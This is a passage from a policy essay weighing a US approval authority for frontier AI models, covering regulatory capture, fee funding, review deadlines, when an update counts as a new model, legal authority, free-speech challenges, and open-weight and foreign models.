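AI is unusually exposed to this because nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, according to Hatheway, and most people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. An authority would have to hire from those companies and would probably lose staff back to them. Higher pay, a waiting period before officials can join a developer, and published test results would help.

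Funding the authority through fees would create a similar problem, because it would depend on money from the companies it judges. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application. If developers paid $4 million for each of 40 frontier models a year, the fees would raise $160 million, 16 times the US centre's budget. Congress could reduce the risk from this dependence by setting the fee in law and charging it whether or not the authority approves the model.

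Opponents can reasonably say that an authority captured by the industry may be worse than none, because its approval reassures the public and keeps out small rivals. The best reply is that without an authority, the developer decides whether a model is safe enough, and the developer has a greater conflict of interest than any official.

### Thirty days or three hundred

An ordinary FDA review takes about ten months, but the lead in AI changes much more often. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into an index of models' abilities. It found that the lead in this index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

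| | 30-day review | 300-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with a seven-week lead | About three-fifths of it | About six times as long |
| Share of a 15-month product life | 7 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Share of a 10-month product life | 10 per cent | Nearly all of it |

The figures for how long each model stays on sale come from *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which opposes approval. If every developer has to wait, the table exaggerates the damage, because each model's replacement would also arrive 300 days late. Each model would stay on sale for about as long as before, and the companies would keep their positions relative to one another. The main harm would be to users, who would get each improvement ten months later.

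A long review would also widen the gap between the models developers can use and those available to the public. During a 300-day wait, a developer could use its new model internally while everyone else relied on models that had been overtaken about six times. That would help an executive who wanted to misuse exclusive access, and would leave hospitals and banks with older defences. The authority could let vetted defenders use the model during the review, but the gap is another reason to supervise internal use.

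Uneven delays may matter more to companies than long ones. If an official took four weeks longer to review one developer's model than a rival's, the delay would use up more than half of the typical lead over competitors. A fixed deadline would limit officials' power to delay a model, but the law must also specify what happens when the authority misses it. Automatic approval would protect companies from a slow authority, though a developer could then benefit if the authority were understaffed. With automatic rejection, developers would suffer from that understaffing. A reasonable compromise is one short extension, which the authority can use only if it names the test that is still unfinished.

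Thirty days is too short for a laboratory trial with human beginners but long enough for many automated tests, because a computer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If the authority examined 40 models a year and each took ten people a month, it would need about 33 full-time staff. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost about $13 million a year, which is more than the US centre's entire budget, and computing would be extra.

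### When an update becomes a new model

An authority could not review every version of a model. But if a rule covered only models trained from scratch, a company could avoid review by adding new abilities to an existing model.

Aviation has a similar problem. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to its 1967 approval of the original 737, which let Boeing avoid some newer requirements and reduce the cost of retraining pilots. The agency had a good reason to allow amendments, since most of a revised plane is already familiar, but the MAX's danger came from the small part that was new.

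The FDA has a more useful method for medical devices that contain AI. Since 2022, a company has been able to ask it to approve a plan that describes future changes to a device and how the company will test them. Once the plan is approved, the company can make those changes without a new application. A frontier developer could fix errors or add a language under a similar plan. It would need a new review if the model did much better on a dangerous test, lost an important safeguard or gained new powers, such as control of a company's payments.

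The authority should compare each update with the version it last reviewed, not with the previous update. Suppose a model completes 10 per cent of a set of difficult hacking tasks when it is approved, and each of ten updates adds two percentage points. No single update looks important, but after all ten the model completes 30 per cent.

The models that Ball expects to keep learning after launch would strain this system. The authority could approve limits on what such a model may learn and require regular tests of a sample of its copies. If the developer could not enforce those limits, the authority would have reason to refuse that kind of learning, but not to stop reviewing models.

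### Whether an agency could act without Congress

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. In 2022 the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, and requiring approval for every frontier model would probably count as one.

The president already has some relevant powers. President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, that made developers report on large training runs, but President Trump later revoked the order. The government also used export control law against Anthropic's models in June. Neither law sets up a general safety test.

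The White House's order of 2 June set up only voluntary reviews. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Rozenshtein and colleagues discussed another voluntary plan, from Ball and Kevin Frazier, that would use the Commerce Department's centre to "kick the tires" of new models.

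The one advantage of voluntary testing is that it can start at once. The government could also refuse to buy models that had not passed, and federal contracts are valuable enough to influence large developers. But a company that expected to fail could decline the test and sell to other customers. A mandatory approval rule therefore needs a statute. A House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the centre harder to abolish, but permanence alone would not give it the power to refuse approval.

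Congress could also give the authority's head a fixed term, but that offers less protection than it once did because the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to dismiss agency heads. Requiring the authority to publish reasons for its decisions and allowing appeals to a court would be harder for a president to get around.

### Approval and free speech

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for AI models before launch would amount to a prior restraint, because the models produce speech. A prior restraint is a government order that blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts nearly always reject such orders.

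Opponents have a fairly direct precedent. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code, because the code was speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court made a new decision.

Supporters' best reply comes from a 2001 ruling by a different appeals court. The court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on posting it online, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A test of whether a model can take over a computer network likewise concerns what the model can do. A model's parameters are also harder to defend as speech than source code, because no person can read them. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat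 a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

The legal risk grows as more tests are added. A rule against political persuasion would be much harder to defend than one against hacking, and American courts would strike down a ban like China's on inciting people to overthrow socialism. A rule against helping with biological weapons falls in between, because the danger comes partly from information.

The burden of proof could be an approval law's weakest point in court. In 1965 the Supreme Court allowed states to license films only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film and proved there that the film was not protected speech. If judges treated models like films, Congress could not simply make the developer prove its model safe. Anthropic's draft bill, under which the government must persuade a judge, would fit this standard better than Tegmark's proposal. No court has decided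 how the standard applies to a frontier model, so a careful law would include short deadlines and quick appeals.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so the authority has to decide before then. This strengthens the case for approval but also makes approval harder to enforce, because anyone can download the model from a single copy on a foreign website.

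Open-weight developers object that a review would mainly hurt universities and small firms. Exempting less capable models would address most of this objection, but it would not help a researcher who wants to study a large company's unpublished model. The authority could allow some of that work under supervision, though this would be a poor substitute for having a copy to change freely.

An American AI authority could more easily regulate foreign companies that want American customers. The FDA inspects drug factories in India and China because their owners want to sell in the United States, and the AI authority could likewise make testing a condition of selling there. It could also bar American cloud companies and app stores from offering unapproved models. But it could not stop a foreign developer from using a dangerous model in its own country, or a criminal from running a downloaded one.

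OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack soon. If so, holding back one American model would only briefly delay the spread of those abilities. The delay might still give software companies several months to repair the flaws that the model can find, but it would be worthwhile only if they used that time. Anthropic tried to give companies time for such repairs by releasing Mythos Preview to defenders first.

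Other countries could also adopt the same tests, which would leave developers with fewer places to avoid them. Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information about AI dangers. Sharing test results would be a modest next step, since each government would still decide what its own companies may launch.
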